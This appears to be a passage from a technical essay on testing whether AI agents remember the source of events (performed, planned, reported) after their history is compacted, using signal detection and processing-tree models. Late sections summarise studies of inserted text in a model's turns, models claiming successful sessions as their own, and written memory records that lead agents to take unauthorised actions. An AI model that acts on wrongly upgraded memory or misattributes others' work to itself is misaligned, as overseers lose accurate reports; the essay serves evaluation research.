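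None of the three is clearly the best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that even for identical answers, whether token probabilities or stated confidence looks better can depend on the choice of measurement. A tester with access to token probabilities should probably start by averaging them over option orders, then check the result against sampled answers.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) suggests a way to measure sensitivity and bias separately. Its diagnostic, FLIPACT, concerns when a model should act, and it gives each question an evidence score from a source outside the model. It then measures how steeply the share of "yes" answers rises with that score, which corresponds to sensitivity, and the score at which answers switch from mostly "no" to mostly "yes", which corresponds to bias. For source memory, a tester could write several versions of a summary line, from "will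 run the migration" to "ran the migration, 4,112 rows updated", and record how often the agent answers "performed" to each. The tester would have to justify ranking the versions by strength of evidence. The test would also measure only how the agent reads compacted text, not how well the compactor wrote it.

Whichever scale the tester uses, they can check whether signal detection describes the agent's answers by deliberately changing the agent's bias. *Represented but misread* reversed the order of the options and told the models that 20, 50 or 80 percent of the texts came from an AI. Either change should move *c* but not sensitivity. For source memory, the tester can tell the agent that most probes concern planned steps, or that few do. If *d*′ changes much, the scale is not separating sensitivity from bias, and the tester should not rely on either *d*′ or *c*.

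### What the errors cost

A difference in bias matters because the two errors have different consequences. Suppose that skipping a step costs 10 units and repeating one costs 1, and that the agent acts on its answers. The cost of the source errors is then

cost = 10 × (planned events called performed) + 1 × (performed events called planned)

X's weighted error total is 10 × 36 + 12 = 372, and Y's is 10 × 24 + 24 = 264. X's total is 41 percent higher, although the two have equal accuracy scores. The 28 planned events that the agent forgot would also go undone. Including them adds 280 to both totals and leaves the difference at 108.

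The ranking depends on the task. If the steps were scripts that raise every price by five percent, repeating one might be worse than skipping it. With the two error costs swapped, X's total would be 156 and Y's would still be 264. X causes 12 more skipped steps than Y and 12 fewer repeated ones, so with equal numbers of performed and planned events, Y has the lower total whenever a skip is assigned a higher cost than a repeat.

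The comparison between X and Y also depends on the mix of events. The test used 100 of each class, but the log of a long session may contain many finished steps and only a few plans. With the same error rates and the original error weights, 200 performed events and 10 planned ones would give X a weighted error total of 60 and Y a total of 72. The totals are equal at ten performed events for every planned one. A tester should therefore take the proportions from unedited logs of the kind of work the agent will do.

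An agent can have a low cost even if its memory is poor. If it called all 144 recognised events planned, its cost in the original test would be only 72, much lower than with X or Y, yet its answers would contain no information about source. Signal detection theory explains why this policy does so well. With equal numbers in each class, the agent minimises cost by answering "performed" only if the evidence is at least ten times as likely for a performed event as for a planned one, which puts the best cut-off at *c* = ln(10)/*d*′. For X's sensitivity (*d*′) of 0.97, the cut-off is 2.38, so high that the agent would almost never answer "performed", and its cost would be 71, only one less than if it called every event planned.

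Better sensitivity would lower that limit. With a *d*′ of 3, the best cut-off would be 0.77 and the source errors would be as bad as about 25 repeated steps. An agent that can query the database could instead check all 144 recognised events, using the summaries that X and Y already produce. If each query counted as a fifth of a repeated step, the checks would be equivalent to about 29 repeated steps.

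## Separating forgetting, confusion and guessing with processing trees

When an agent says that it performed a migration it had only planned, it may remember that the migration came up and have guessed only the source, or it may have forgotten the migration and guessed both that it came up and its source. The measures *d*′ and *c* do not show how often each happens, but a multinomial processing tree can estimate this. It models each answer as the result of a short series of steps, each with some probability of success, and estimates those probabilities from the counts of answers.

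Batchelder and Riefer introduced a family of these trees for source memory in *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring* (1990). Riefer, Hu and Batchelder later argued in *Response Strategies in Source Monitoring* that several response biases can interact in one experiment, so a model has to measure them separately from memory. Many psychologists now use the two-high-threshold model, which Bayen, Murnane and Erdfelder published in 1996.

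### The steps behind an answer

*Refining Bayesian hierarchical MPT modeling* describes the simplest form of the model, which has four probabilities. For an agent choosing between "performed" and "planned", they are:

- *D*, the probability that the agent detects that a real event came up, or that a lure did not
- *d*, the probability that it knows the source of an event it has detected
- *b*, the probability that it guesses that an undetected event came up
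- *g*, the probability that it guesses "performed" when it does not know the source

Suppose the probe concerns a performed event. If the agent detects the event and knows its source, it answers "performed", which has probability *Dd*. If it detects the event without knowing the source, it guesses, and answers "performed" with probability *g*. If it fails to detect the event, it first guesses whether the event came up and, if it guesses yes, also guesses a source. Multiplying the probabilities along each path and adding the paths that lead to the same answer gives

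P("performed") = *Dd* + *D*(1 − *d*)*g* + (1 − *D*)*bg*

P("planned") = *D*(1 − *d*)(1 − *g*) + (1 − *D*)*b*(1 − *g*)

P("did not come up") = (1 − *D*)(1 − *b*)

For a planned event, only the *Dd* path changes its ending, because an agent that knows the source now answers "planned":

P("performed") = *D*(1 − *d*)*g* + (1 − *D*)*bg*

P("planned") = *Dd* + *D*(1 − *d*)(1 − *g*) + (1 − *D*)*b*(1 − *g*)

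P("did not come up") = (1 − *D*)(1 − *b*)

A lure has no source to know, and an agent that detects it answers "did not come up":

P("performed") = (1 − *D*)*bg*

P("planned") = (1 − *D*)*b*(1 − *g*)

P("did not come up") = *D* + (1 − *D*)(1 − *b*)

The model's thresholds are called high because they are never crossed by mistake. In the model, an agent may guess wrongly, but it never detects an event that did not occur or remembers the wrong source.

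### Solving the table for X and Y

With either compactor in the earlier example, the agent accepts 72 percent of real events and 12 percent of lures. The equations make these rates *D* + (1 − *D*)*b* and (1 − *D*)*b*, so *D* is the difference between them, .60, and *b* is .12/.40, or .30. Subtracting the share of planned events called performed from the share of performed events called performed cancels the guesses and leaves *Dd*. The result is .60 − .36 = .24 with X and .48 − .24 = .24 with Y, so *d* is .24/.60, or .40, with both. The last parameter, *g*, is the share of accepted lures that the agent calls performed, which is 9/12, or .75, with X and 6/12, or .50, with Y.

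These values reproduce every count in the original table. They also show how the agent arrived at its answers about the 100 planned events:

| What happened | Answer | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected, source known | "planned" | 24 | 24 |
| Detected, source guessed | "performed" | 27 | 18 |
| Detected, source guessed | "planned" | 9 | 18 |
| Not detected, everything guessed | "performed" | 9 | 6 |
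| Not detected, everything guessed | "planned" | 3 | 6 |
| Not detected | "did not come up" | 28 | 28 |

On this account, X and Y preserve the same information, and the extra skipped migrations with X come entirely from guessing. The values in the table also show how a longer summary could lead the agent to mistake more plans for completed actions. If a longer version of X's text let the agent detect every event but left *d* at .40 and *g* at .75, the agent would no longer forget any of the 100 plans, but it would call 45 of them performed instead of 36. This is because it would recognise more plans without being any better at identifying their source.

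A simpler correction would subtract the answers to lures from the answers to real events. *The contribution of semantic control to elaborative episodic encoding* warns that corrections based on lures alone mix guessing with detection. With X, the agent labels 60 performed events and 9 lures as performed, so subtraction would suggest that it remembered the source of 51 events. According to the tree, it knew only 24 of those sources and guessed the other 27 after detecting the event.

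### What the lures make it possible to estimate

The full two-high-threshold model has eight parameters. It allows a different *D* for performed events, planned events and lures, and a different *d* for performed and planned events. It also has one *b* and two probabilities of guessing "performed", *a* for detected events and *g* for undetected ones. The table provides only six independent frequencies, because the three answers in each row must add up to 100, so many sets of eight values would fit it equally well. *TreeBUGS* (Heck, Arnold and Arnold, 2017) gets unique estimates by setting the three *D*s equal, the two *d*s equal and *a* equal to *g*, which leaves the four parameters used above. A tester could also estimate *a* and *g* separately while keeping the other restrictions, and for X both are .75.

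Without lures, the tester could still find the product *Dd* and *g*, but not *D*, *d* or *b*. A recognition rate of 72 percent could mean that the agent detected 72 percent of events and never guessed, which would make *d* .33, or that it detected only 24 percent and accepted many of the rest by guessing, which could make *d* as high as 1. Lures rule out most of this range by showing how often the agent accepts an event it has no memory of.

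They do so only with an assumption about how the agent rejects them. Batchelder and Riefer's original model assumed that people could not detect that an item was new, so they could correctly reject it only by guessing. Under that assumption, X's results give a *D* of .68, a *d* of .35 and a *b* of .12, and the fit is again perfect. An agent can sometimes detect a lure, for example if its summary lists every test it wrote and the lure is not on the list, but it may not do so exactly as often as it detects real events. A tester can check this by telling the agent in some runs that most probes concern real events and in others that few do. If this changes only *b*, plotting acceptance of real events against acceptance of lures gives a straight line. The line meets the vertical axis at the *D* for real events, and once that is known, the slope gives the *D* for lures. The choice of model does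 not affect the comparison here, since X and Y have the same *D*, *d* and *b* under either one.

### Testing the fit

Four parameters and six frequencies leave two degrees of freedom, so the data can contradict the model. The usual test compares the observed counts *O* with the counts *E* that the fitted model predicts:

*G*² = 2 × Σ *O* × ln(*O*/*E*)

A perfect fit gives 0. With two degrees of freedom, chance alone produces a value above 5.99 about 5 percent of the time.

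Suppose a third compactor, Z, preserves performed events better than planned ones. The agent recognises 84 performed events and 60 planned ones, but sorts the recognised events into the two classes in the same proportions as with X, and treats lures the same way. The model allows only one recognition rate for real events, so it uses the average, 72 percent, and returns the same four estimates as for X. But *G*² is 14.6, which shows that the restrictions are wrong. Allowing separate detection rates for performed and planned events would bring the model close to the data. This misfit is likely with agents, because performed events usually have longer log entries.

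A good fit does not prove that the agent followed the steps in the tree. Suppose a summary keeps all 200 real events but describes 20 of the 100 planned ones as finished, and the agent reads it perfectly and rejects every lure. The tree fits these results exactly, with a *D* of 1, a *d* of .80 and a *g* of 1. The agent never guessed. Its 20 errors came from false statements in the summary, which the high threshold does not allow for. A developer would conclude from the fit that the agent always guesses "performed" when it does not know, but changing how it guesses would leave all 20 errors in place. The tester can find the cause by looking up the events in the compacted text.

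### All-or-none memory or degrees of evidence

The tree's estimate of source memory is the same with X and Y, although *d*′ was slightly higher for X, because the two methods treat partial evidence differently. Signal detection theory allows for degrees of evidence about a source, whereas in the tree the agent either knows the source or has no information about it. Changing *g* therefore moves the agent along a straight ROC, where the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by a constant amount, here .333 for the recognised events.

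The results for X and Y do not distinguish between these theories. On the signal detection curve that passes through Y's result, an agent that mislabelled half of the planned events it recognised as "performed" would correctly label about 58 of the 72 performed events it recognised. With X, the agent correctly labelled 60, which is close to that prediction.

Psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether source memory is better described by a threshold model or a signal detection model. In *Measuring Memory Factors in Source Monitoring* (1994), Batchelder, Riefer and Hu defended their threshold model against a signal detection critique. They called the model a good approximation and questioned whether standard ROC analysis was valid for source monitoring. In 1999, Andrew Yonelinas reported nearly straight source ROCs from three experiments, which supported a threshold.

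*An Analysis of Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* (Slotnick, Klein and colleagues, 2000) then reported curved source ROCs in all three of its experiments. Participants heard words in a male or a female voice and later rated how sure they were of each word and its voice. The threshold model never fitted the source ROCs adequately. The continuous model always fitted better, though not always well. However, a further test, which checked whether the ROCs were straight after a *z* transformation, favoured the threshold model in two of the experiments.

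Slotnick and colleagues also suggested that other researchers had found straight lines because they pooled all the words. Pooling mixes words that people recognise confidently with words they barely recognise, whose sources they mostly guess, and this flattens the curve. In the third experiment, source *d*′ was 1.08 for all words and 1.66 for those recognised with the highest confidence. When Slotnick and Dodson reanalysed Yonelinas's data in 2005, the confidently recognised items also produced a curve.

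But a curve made from confidence ratings does not rule out a threshold. Klauer and Kellen showed in 2010 that all-or-none memory can produce such a curve if people in the same memory state do not always choose the same rating. Harlow and Donaldson avoided such ratings in 2013 by pairing words with points on a circle and asking people to mark the remembered point. As a threshold predicts, a mixture of answers near the right place and answers scattered evenly around the circle explained the results better than a single spread of errors. Later work that also modelled response times again supported a threshold, even for recognised words. Some of the scattered answers turned out to be the locations of other words rather than guesses.

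The human evidence therefore does not settle which model a tester should use for agents, but an experiment could. The models differ most when the agent is very reluctant to answer "performed". If it answers "performed" for only 5 percent of recognised planned events, the tree for Y predicts that it will correctly classify 38 percent of recognised performed events, or about 28 of 72, while signal detection theory predicts 22 percent, or about 16. A tester could create this reluctance by telling the agent that nearly all probes concern planned steps. The agent should give plain answers instead of ratings, because of Klauer and Kellen's objection.

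A more direct test uses the compacted text, which has no counterpart in experiments on people. The tester selects events that the agent recognises but whose class the text does not state. These events come from matched logs, so their content does not reveal their class. If the tree model is right, the agent will call equal shares of the performed and planned events "performed". If the shares were 70 and 50 percent, the agent would have partial evidence, perhaps from a row count or the order of the sentences, and signal detection would be the better description.

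### Trees for four classes

*Source memory for advertisements* uses a three-source version of the model. The third source adds four parameters: its own *D* and *d*, and its own guessing probabilities for detected and undetected items. Extending the pattern to performed, reported, inferred and planned events gives 16 parameters. The agent can give five answers to each of five kinds of probe, including lures, so the data contain 20 independent frequencies.

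The parameters may not have unique estimates even when there are more frequencies than parameters. If the agent guesses sources in the same way whether or not it detected the event, there are only five recognition rates from which to estimate six parameters, the five *D*s and *b*. A practical starting point is one *D* for everything, a separate *d* for each class, one *b* and three guessing probabilities (the fourth follows from the others). This model has nine parameters and leaves 11 degrees of freedom.

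With four classes, the tree also predicts that when an agent does not know an event's source, its guess does not depend on the true class. Suppose the agent mislabels 30 inferred events, 24 as reported and 6 as performed, and 30 planned events, 6 as reported and 24 as performed. No single set of guessing probabilities can produce both patterns, so the agent must know something about the events it gets wrong.

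People have partial knowledge of this kind. Slotnick and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with male and female voices, in which people who picked the wrong voice often picked another of the same gender. *Emotional valence boosts partial and specific source memory* uses a tree with a separate step for partial source memory, in which someone remembers the category of a source but not the exact source. A tester could add a similar step for an agent that knows an action was its own but not whether it carried the action out. This would separate the confusion in the migration example from a blind guess among four classes.

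### Guessing from what usually happens

People who do not remember where an item came from often choose a plausible source. Johnson, Raye, Foley and Foley found in 1981 that people who wrongly accepted a new item tended to attribute it to someone else rather than themselves, a bias they called the "it had to be you" effect. An agent would show something similar if it labelled most of the lures it accepted as "reported". The Gemma model that attributed its own words to the user may have had an extreme bias of this kind.

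General knowledge can also affect the guess. *Memory and metamemory for social interactions* describes a test in which people decide whether they saw an object in a kitchen, in a bathroom or not at all. Of the 32 new objects, 16 are typical of a kitchen and 16 of a bathroom, so researchers can see whether people who have no memory of an object assign it to the room where it belongs.

In 2011, Bayen and Kuhlmann tested whether people instead match their guesses to the pattern they notice during the experiment. People guessed from general knowledge when a second task made the pattern hard to notice, but their guesses followed the pattern when it contradicted that knowledge.

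An agent might have a comparable general belief that routine steps, such as saving a file, get done, while risky ones, such as changing a live database, wait for approval. The control without any history measures these beliefs directly. To test whether the agent also learns from the session, a tester could write some logs in which the agent carried out most of the risky steps and others in which it only planned them. If its guesses about risky lures changed to match, it would be using the summary as evidence of how this session usually went.

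A tree with a single *g* hides such differences. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) uses a similar tree to study people's memory of what they made with or without AI. It estimates one average guessing tendency per person for ideas and another for elaborations. For an agent, the tester could include both routine and risky lures and estimate a separate *g* for each kind of step.

With matched logs, using a single *g* would bias the estimate of *d* only slightly, because each kind of step is performed as often as it is planned. Unedited logs can bias it more. Suppose that 80 of 100 performed events are routine and 80 of 100 planned events are risky, and that an agent which does not know the source guesses "performed" for 90 percent of routine steps and 60 percent of risky ones. If *D* is .60, *d* is .40 and *b* is .30, as before, a tree with one *g* would fit these results well but estimate *d* at about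 .54, because the tester would be counting the agent's good guesses as memory.

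## Confidence in source judgements, and a test on language models

An agent that has to guess where a memory came from may still know that it is guessing. If it is less confident when it gets the source wrong than when it gets it right, it can check its doubtful answers before it acts. *Measuring metacognitive performance* argues similarly that people can weigh an action's benefits and drawbacks better if they know how far to trust the belief behind it.

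An agent with unlimited free checks would not need this ability, but checks can be expensive, for example when only a person knows whether someone finished a step. The ratings that the agent gave with compactor Y's text show how confidence helps:

| Answer | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surely performed | 24 | 8 | 25% |
| Probably performed | 24 | 16 | 40% |
| Probably planned | 24 | 16 | 40% |
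| Surely planned | 24 | 8 | 25% |

As before, a skipped step adds 10 units of loss and a repeated one adds 1. Suppose a check adds 3, because the agent has to ask someone. Checking a "probably performed" answer prevents a skipped step 40 percent of the time, so it avoids 4 units of loss on average and is worth doing. Checking a "surely performed" answer avoids only 2.5. If the agent checks just the 40 "probably performed" answers, its total loss falls from 264 to 224. If it checks all 72 "performed" answers, the total is 240.

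### Gamma, type 2 AUC and meta-d′

Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones, from metacognitive bias, a general tendency towards high or low confidence. An agent that claims to be 99 percent sure of everything has strong bias and no sensitivity, so it cannot use its ratings to decide what to check.

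The Goodman-Kruskal gamma measures sensitivity by comparing every right answer with every wrong one. *C* is the number of pairs in which the right answer has the higher rating, and *D* is the number in which the wrong answer does. Ties do not count.

γ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

Gamma is 1 if every right answer ranks above every wrong one in confidence, 0 if confidence is unrelated to accuracy, and −1 if the order is completely reversed. With Y, the agent is "sure" of 48 of its 96 right answers and 16 of its 48 wrong ones. *C* is therefore 48 × 32 = 1,536, *D* is 48 × 16 = 768, and gamma is .33.

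The type 2 AUC uses the same pairs but counts each tie as half. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is also the area under an ROC curve that compares right answers with wrong ones instead of two classes of event. An area of .5 means that confidence is no guide to accuracy. Below .5, the agent tends to be surer of its wrong answers, so checking the least confident answers first would be worse than checking at random. Y's ratings give an area of .58.

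Fleming and Lau prefer the type 2 AUC to gamma because a general tendency to give high ratings can change gamma even if sensitivity stays the same. But both measures depend on how hard the task is. If an agent has no source memory, its right answers are lucky guesses, so its confidence ratings can't distinguish them from wrong ones. Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on human data in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* and found that gamma and the type 2 AUC both rose steeply as the task became easier. A compactor that keeps more sources will therefore probably seem to improve the agent's confidence judgements too.

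A third measure, meta-*d*′, helps separate the two effects. It is the *d*′ at which an ideal judge would have produced the observed ratings, so a tester can divide it by the agent's actual *d*′. Y's ratings give a meta-*d*′ of about 0.70 and a *d*′ of 0.86, so the agent's confidence reflects about 80 percent of the evidence behind its answers. The AUC of .58 is low mainly because that evidence is weak; even an ideal judge with a *d*′ of 0.86 and a finely graded scale would reach only about .64. Rahnev found that the ratio depends much less on difficulty, though it tends to fall slightly on easier tasks. He recommends at least 100 answers per person when comparing people, which is a sensible minimum for comparing compactors too.

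Researchers already use these measures on models' factual answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) computes a type 2 AUC from the probabilities a model assigned to the words of its answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) trained small Qwen models to judge their own answers and raised their AUC to about .75. A similar method might work for source judgements, but a developer would have to test it.

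### Six models and a list of words

Ranjan and colleagues' word-pair test, published in July 2026, measured confidence as well as source accuracy. It covered six models: Google's Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters, a variant of each that Google trained to run at lower numerical precision, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4. In each trial, the model either copied the second word of a pair or was given only the first word and filled in the blank. It later judged the source of the second word and rated its confidence in that judgement from 1 to 6.

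In the first experiment, the models judged the source of each word straight after writing it. All six correctly identified all of their own words, while accuracy on supplied words ranged from 47.9 to 100 percent. The perfect score on their own words is weak evidence of source memory, because the prompt with the blank was only a few lines earlier and most of the models were biased towards answering "own".

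In the second experiment, the models worked through a block of 10 or 20 pairs, split evenly between the two kinds, before answering any source questions. Each question showed the first word of a pair and asked about the second. In half of the 4,800 conversations, the models received feedback on every response.

| Judged after a block | Supplied words | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 66.4% | 47.6% |
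| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% |

The advantage had moved from self-generated words to supplied ones. Ranjan and colleagues consider this consistent with the source monitoring framework, in which perceived events leave more detail than imagined ones. But response bias explains most of the gap. Without feedback, the models answered "supplied" about 69 percent of the time. A model with the same bias and no source memory would be right on about 69 percent of supplied words and 31 percent of its own, and the actual scores are only about 7 points higher on each. The questions may have encouraged this bias. The user had supplied the first word of every pair, so a model that judged the word shown in the question instead of its partner would always answer "supplied".

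Without feedback, most models had a signal-detection score (*d*′) near 0, which supports this interpretation. Llama 3.3 was the exception, scoring 2.01 when the block contained five words of each kind and 1.62 when it contained ten. Feedback raised its score on the shorter blocks to 2.28. The highest possible score on such short tests is 2.77, so Llama made fewer than one mistake per conversation on average. Some of this gain may have come from reading the feedback, which named the kind of trial the model had just completed and so left a written source label for each word in the conversation.

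Feedback had the opposite effect on the smaller Gemma 3. Its *d*′ on the shorter blocks fell to −0.95, which means that it could partly tell the two kinds of word apart but tended to give the wrong label. Swapping all its answers would have changed the score to +0.95. A tester who saw only the low accuracy might wrongly conclude that the model had forgotten the sources. The cause of the reversal is unclear. The model may have attached labels to the wrong pairs, because feedback on each pair arrived in the same message as the next pair. But the pairs were in random order, so this mistake would produce only a slight reversal.

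### Confidence that points the wrong way

The models' confidence ratings were little help in finding these mistakes. In the second experiment, across conversations with both right and wrong answers, the average rating was only 0.001 points higher for right answers on the six-point scale. The ratings depended far more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was right.

Llama 3.3 had the most surprising result. On the shorter blocks with feedback, where its source judgements were best, its type 2 AUC was .34. This average leaves out conversations without a mistake, because the measure needs at least one wrong answer. Ranjan and colleagues attribute the low value to differences in confidence between the two kinds of word. A made-up conversation with ten answers shows how this can happen:

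| True source | Answer | Number of answers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | own (right) | 5 | 4 |
| Supplied | supplied (right) | 3 | 6 |
| Supplied | own (wrong) | 2 | 5 |

Every right answer about a supplied word has a higher rating than every wrong one, so the type 2 AUC for those words alone is 1. But for all ten answers together it is .375, because the five right answers about own words have the lowest ratings.

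This explains the number but does not make the ratings more useful. An agent cannot sort its answers by true source, because that is what it is trying to find out. If the agent in this example checked its least confident answers first, it would check five right answers before reaching a mistake.

Scores for each true source can also mislead in the other direction. Ranjan and colleagues report higher sensitivity for supplied words than for own words. But a model that reports more confidence whenever it answers "supplied" would have a positive gamma on supplied words and a negative one on its own, even if its confidence did not otherwise distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A tester of compactors should calculate the type 2 AUC separately for each type of answer the agent gives. For "performed" answers, this would measure whether the agent reports less confidence when the step was only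 planned. The agent needs that information before it skips the step.

### When a model copies the wrong word

Sometimes a model miscopied the supplied word, which Ranjan and colleagues call a reading hallucination. In the first experiment, the smaller Gemma 3 miscopied 63.2 percent of supplied words when it did the whole trial in one reply, and 10.4 percent when it did the steps in separate turns.

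Suppose the user supplies "pillow" and the model writes "blanket". If the model says that the second word was its own, a scorer will mark a source error, even though the model did produce "blanket". The failure happened earlier, at encoding, when the word first entered the model's record.

Scoring encoding and source errors together can hide what changed. Gemma copied far more words correctly in separate turns than when it did everything in one reply, but its source judgement was much worse. It attributed only 53.5 percent of the correctly copied words to the user, compared with 100 percent in one reply. After a block of trials, excluding miscopied words did not bring accuracy close to 100 percent for the models as a group, so encoding errors cannot explain the poor results there.

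An agent can make the same mistake with a tool result or a document. If a specification limits phone numbers to 15 digits and the agent writes down 16, "Where did the 16-digit limit come from?" has no correct answer among the usual classes, because the agent did not infer the limit and nobody reported it. A tester should compare the agent's first restatement of each event with the original entry, count mismatches as encoding errors, and calculate source scores from the rest. The tester should also compare the compacted text with the original entries, since a compactor can change a number too.

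### How far the result reaches

Google and Meta released these models in 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The experiment used single words with two possible sources, so it did not test whether a model can tell a plan from a completed act. It also had no lures, so the results do not show whether a model forgot a pair or confused its source.

Most importantly for agents, the experiment involved no compaction. The original prompts, with their blanks and supplied words, stayed in the conversation, so the experiment is closest to the control in which an agent answers with its full history. It is evidence that a model can misjudge sources even with the record in its context, which is a reason to run that control, but it does not measure how much compaction adds to the errors.

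Anyone who repeats the experiment should also check that each conversation fits in the context window. Ranjan and colleagues used the default window length of the software that ran the models. If a default is too short for a conversation, the software may drop the oldest pairs, and the resulting errors would look like poor source memory.

### Do newer models recognise their own output?

In related tests, researchers have examined whether stronger models can recognise text they wrote. A model can sometimes do this without remembering writing it. *AwarenessBench* (2026) describes its own test as "amnesic authorship attribution", based on regularities in the text instead of recall. After compaction, style would be a poor guide to where a statement came from, because a model that summarises its own session also rewrites the user's statements in its own style.

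High accuracy on these tests can also come from a bias towards one answer. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that most models almost never said a text was their own, so they were right about other models' texts and missed nearly all of theirs.

Some models appear to use more than style. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4.1 read a sentence and gave the first word that came to mind. Lindsey replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added the model's internal pattern for "bread" while it was processing the sentence, it often accepted the word as intended and sometimes invented a reason for it. Adding the pattern only after the word had appeared did not have this effect.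 The model therefore seemed to use its internal representations from before the answer to judge whether the word was intended, although Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found something similar in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to think of a food, inserted the opening "Haggis is" into its reply, and later asked whether someone else had written that opening. It usually said yes. When they replaced its stored internal states for the user's question with those from a question about haggis, it stopped reporting the insertion. In a separate test, models were more certain of the next word when continuing their own text than another model's, but this effect relied on a different mechanism.

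Compaction would remove the internal states that the comparison depends on in both experiments, because once a summary replaces the original text, the model computes new states from the summary. An agent might therefore notice a false sentence about its actions while it still has the full history, but have nothing to compare the sentence with after compaction. Neither experiment tested this, and Asvin G. and Lindsey note that they did not study agents, whose histories mix their own text with tool output.

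Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) included agents in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They first inserted text that argued against a model's usual preferences into its side of a conversation, then asked the model whether it had written the text. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 percent of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never denied writing text that was its own. When models only had to continue a conversation, they almost never mentioned that someone had replaced one of their turns.

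On records of programming work, the models' answers often depended on cues other than authorship. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a session as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing nearly every session, including most of its own successful ones. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that the test software had added to another model's messages, and removing the tags changed its answers substantially.

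Both problems could affect a test with matched logs. If an agent tends to claim successes, it may remember a subagent's successful migration as its own and its own failed attempt as the subagent's, so each source needs a similar share of failures. The inserted events also need the same formatting as the rest of the log. Before compaction, a tester can ask separate copies of the agent which entries someone else inserted. If the copies pick inserted entries at a higher rate than real ones, the logs need revising.

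## Whether the source is lost in writing or in reading

An agent can mistake a planned migration for a finished one in two ways. If the summary lists the migration as done, the writer lost the source. If the summary correctly lists it under next steps but the agent deploys the new code anyway, the reader had the source and did not use it. A better compaction prompt would prevent only the first failure.

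### Crossing the summary with the reader

To tell the two failures apart, a tester can put the same probes to the same reader with three texts: the summary as written, an ideal summary in which the tester has corrected every wrong or missing source and changed nothing else, and the full history. If an error disappears when the ideal summary replaces the written one, it came from writing. If it remains, and the reader answers correctly from the full history, it came from reading.

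These hypothetical scores give the share of events that two readers assign to the right class:

| | Written summary | Ideal summary | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 61% | 91% | 94% |
| Reader B | 58% | 67% | 92% |

Compaction lowers the two readers' scores by about the same amount, 33 and 34 percentage points. Correcting the summary restores 30 of those points for reader A but only 9 for reader B. A developer who saw only the losses from compaction would probably try the same repair for both, but reader B needs a summary that presents sources differently, or instructions on how to use them.

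The ideal summary should contain the same events as the written one. If the tester restores events that the writer left out, the comparison measures forgetting as well as source errors, so that version should be a separate condition. Any edit can change a model's answers, so the tester also needs a control edit of similar size that is unrelated to source.

A short, accurate record can be easier to use than a complete log, so the full-history score is not always a ceiling. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) tested memory for permissions, such as a buyer's authority to order lunches from one supplier. In their benchmark, a writer updates a record of current permissions as messages arrive, and a reader then handles requests using only that record. Their two readers made no mistakes when the record was correct. When given the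 full history of the cybersecurity cases, the readers took 43 of 128 unauthorised actions and failed to take 35 of 128 authorised ones.

Cerruti and colleagues also swapped the record while keeping the reader and the request fixed. They picked cases in which the written record wrongly showed an action as permitted. The readers took the action in 386 of 390 trials with the incorrect record and in 1 of 390 with a correct one. When both readers worked from the same record, they agreed on at least 98 percent of requests. These results trace the failure to how the record was written, but partly by design, because the researchers used only readers that made no mistakes with correct records.

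A summary's timing can matter as well as its wording. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, had a small model summarise its work on mathematics problems at fixed intervals. After a summary, the model's answer changed between right and wrong in 2,495 cases, and 1,009 of those changes were from right to wrong. A tester who compares two writers should therefore have both write their summaries at the same point in the log.

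### How often writers drop the source

In August 2026 Zhan and colleagues published AuthMem-Bench, which tests writing and reading separately. It contains 350 pairs of customer-service histories. The two histories in a pair contain the same claim and differ only in who states it. In one history, for example, the user says their home city is Asterhaven. In the other, this claim appears only in a third-party report included in a tool result.

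The benchmark pairs each of seven models with each of seven memory writers, which are prompts that tell the model what to store. Five come from existing memory systems such as Mem0 and LangMem. The model turns each history into at most 16 short memories for future conversations. This is a looser task than compaction, because the model has no unfinished work to hand over and can leave out most of the history.

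For each history in which the user had not stated the claim, a judge model then checked whether the claim appeared in the memories. Retention is the share of these histories in which it did. A retained claim counts as upgraded if any memory presents it without its limiting source. For example, "The user's home city is Asterhaven" is an upgrade unless "a third-party report says" precedes it.

The main score counts upgrades among all these histories. Dividing it by retention gives the share of retained claims that lost their source. This is the writer's counterpart of conditional source accuracy, except that it counts errors instead of correct sources.

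| Writing condition | Retained | Upgraded, of all claims | Upgraded, of retained claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the seven prompts | 26.0% | 17.8% | 68% |
| Told to store the claim | 83.5% | 55.8% | 67% |
| Told to store the claim and keep its source | 82.5% | 9.9% | 12% |

Writers left out 74 percent of the claims and removed the source from two thirds of the rest, so only 8.2 percent of the claims reached memory with their source intact. The 17.8 percent in the first row is a share of all claims, including those left out, so it does not show that writers usually keep the source.

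The unconditional rate also makes the second row look three times worse than the first, although the writers upgraded about the same share of the claims they kept. The fairest baseline for the second row is the neutral prompt, which the researchers extended to make the prompt for that row. With the neutral prompt alone, the writers kept 25.3 percent of all claims and upgraded 21.6 percent, so 85 percent of the kept claims lost their source. Forcing the writers to store the claim therefore lowered the conditional rate from 85 to 67 percent. This may be because a writer that can choose tends to keep the claims it has already misread as facts about the user.

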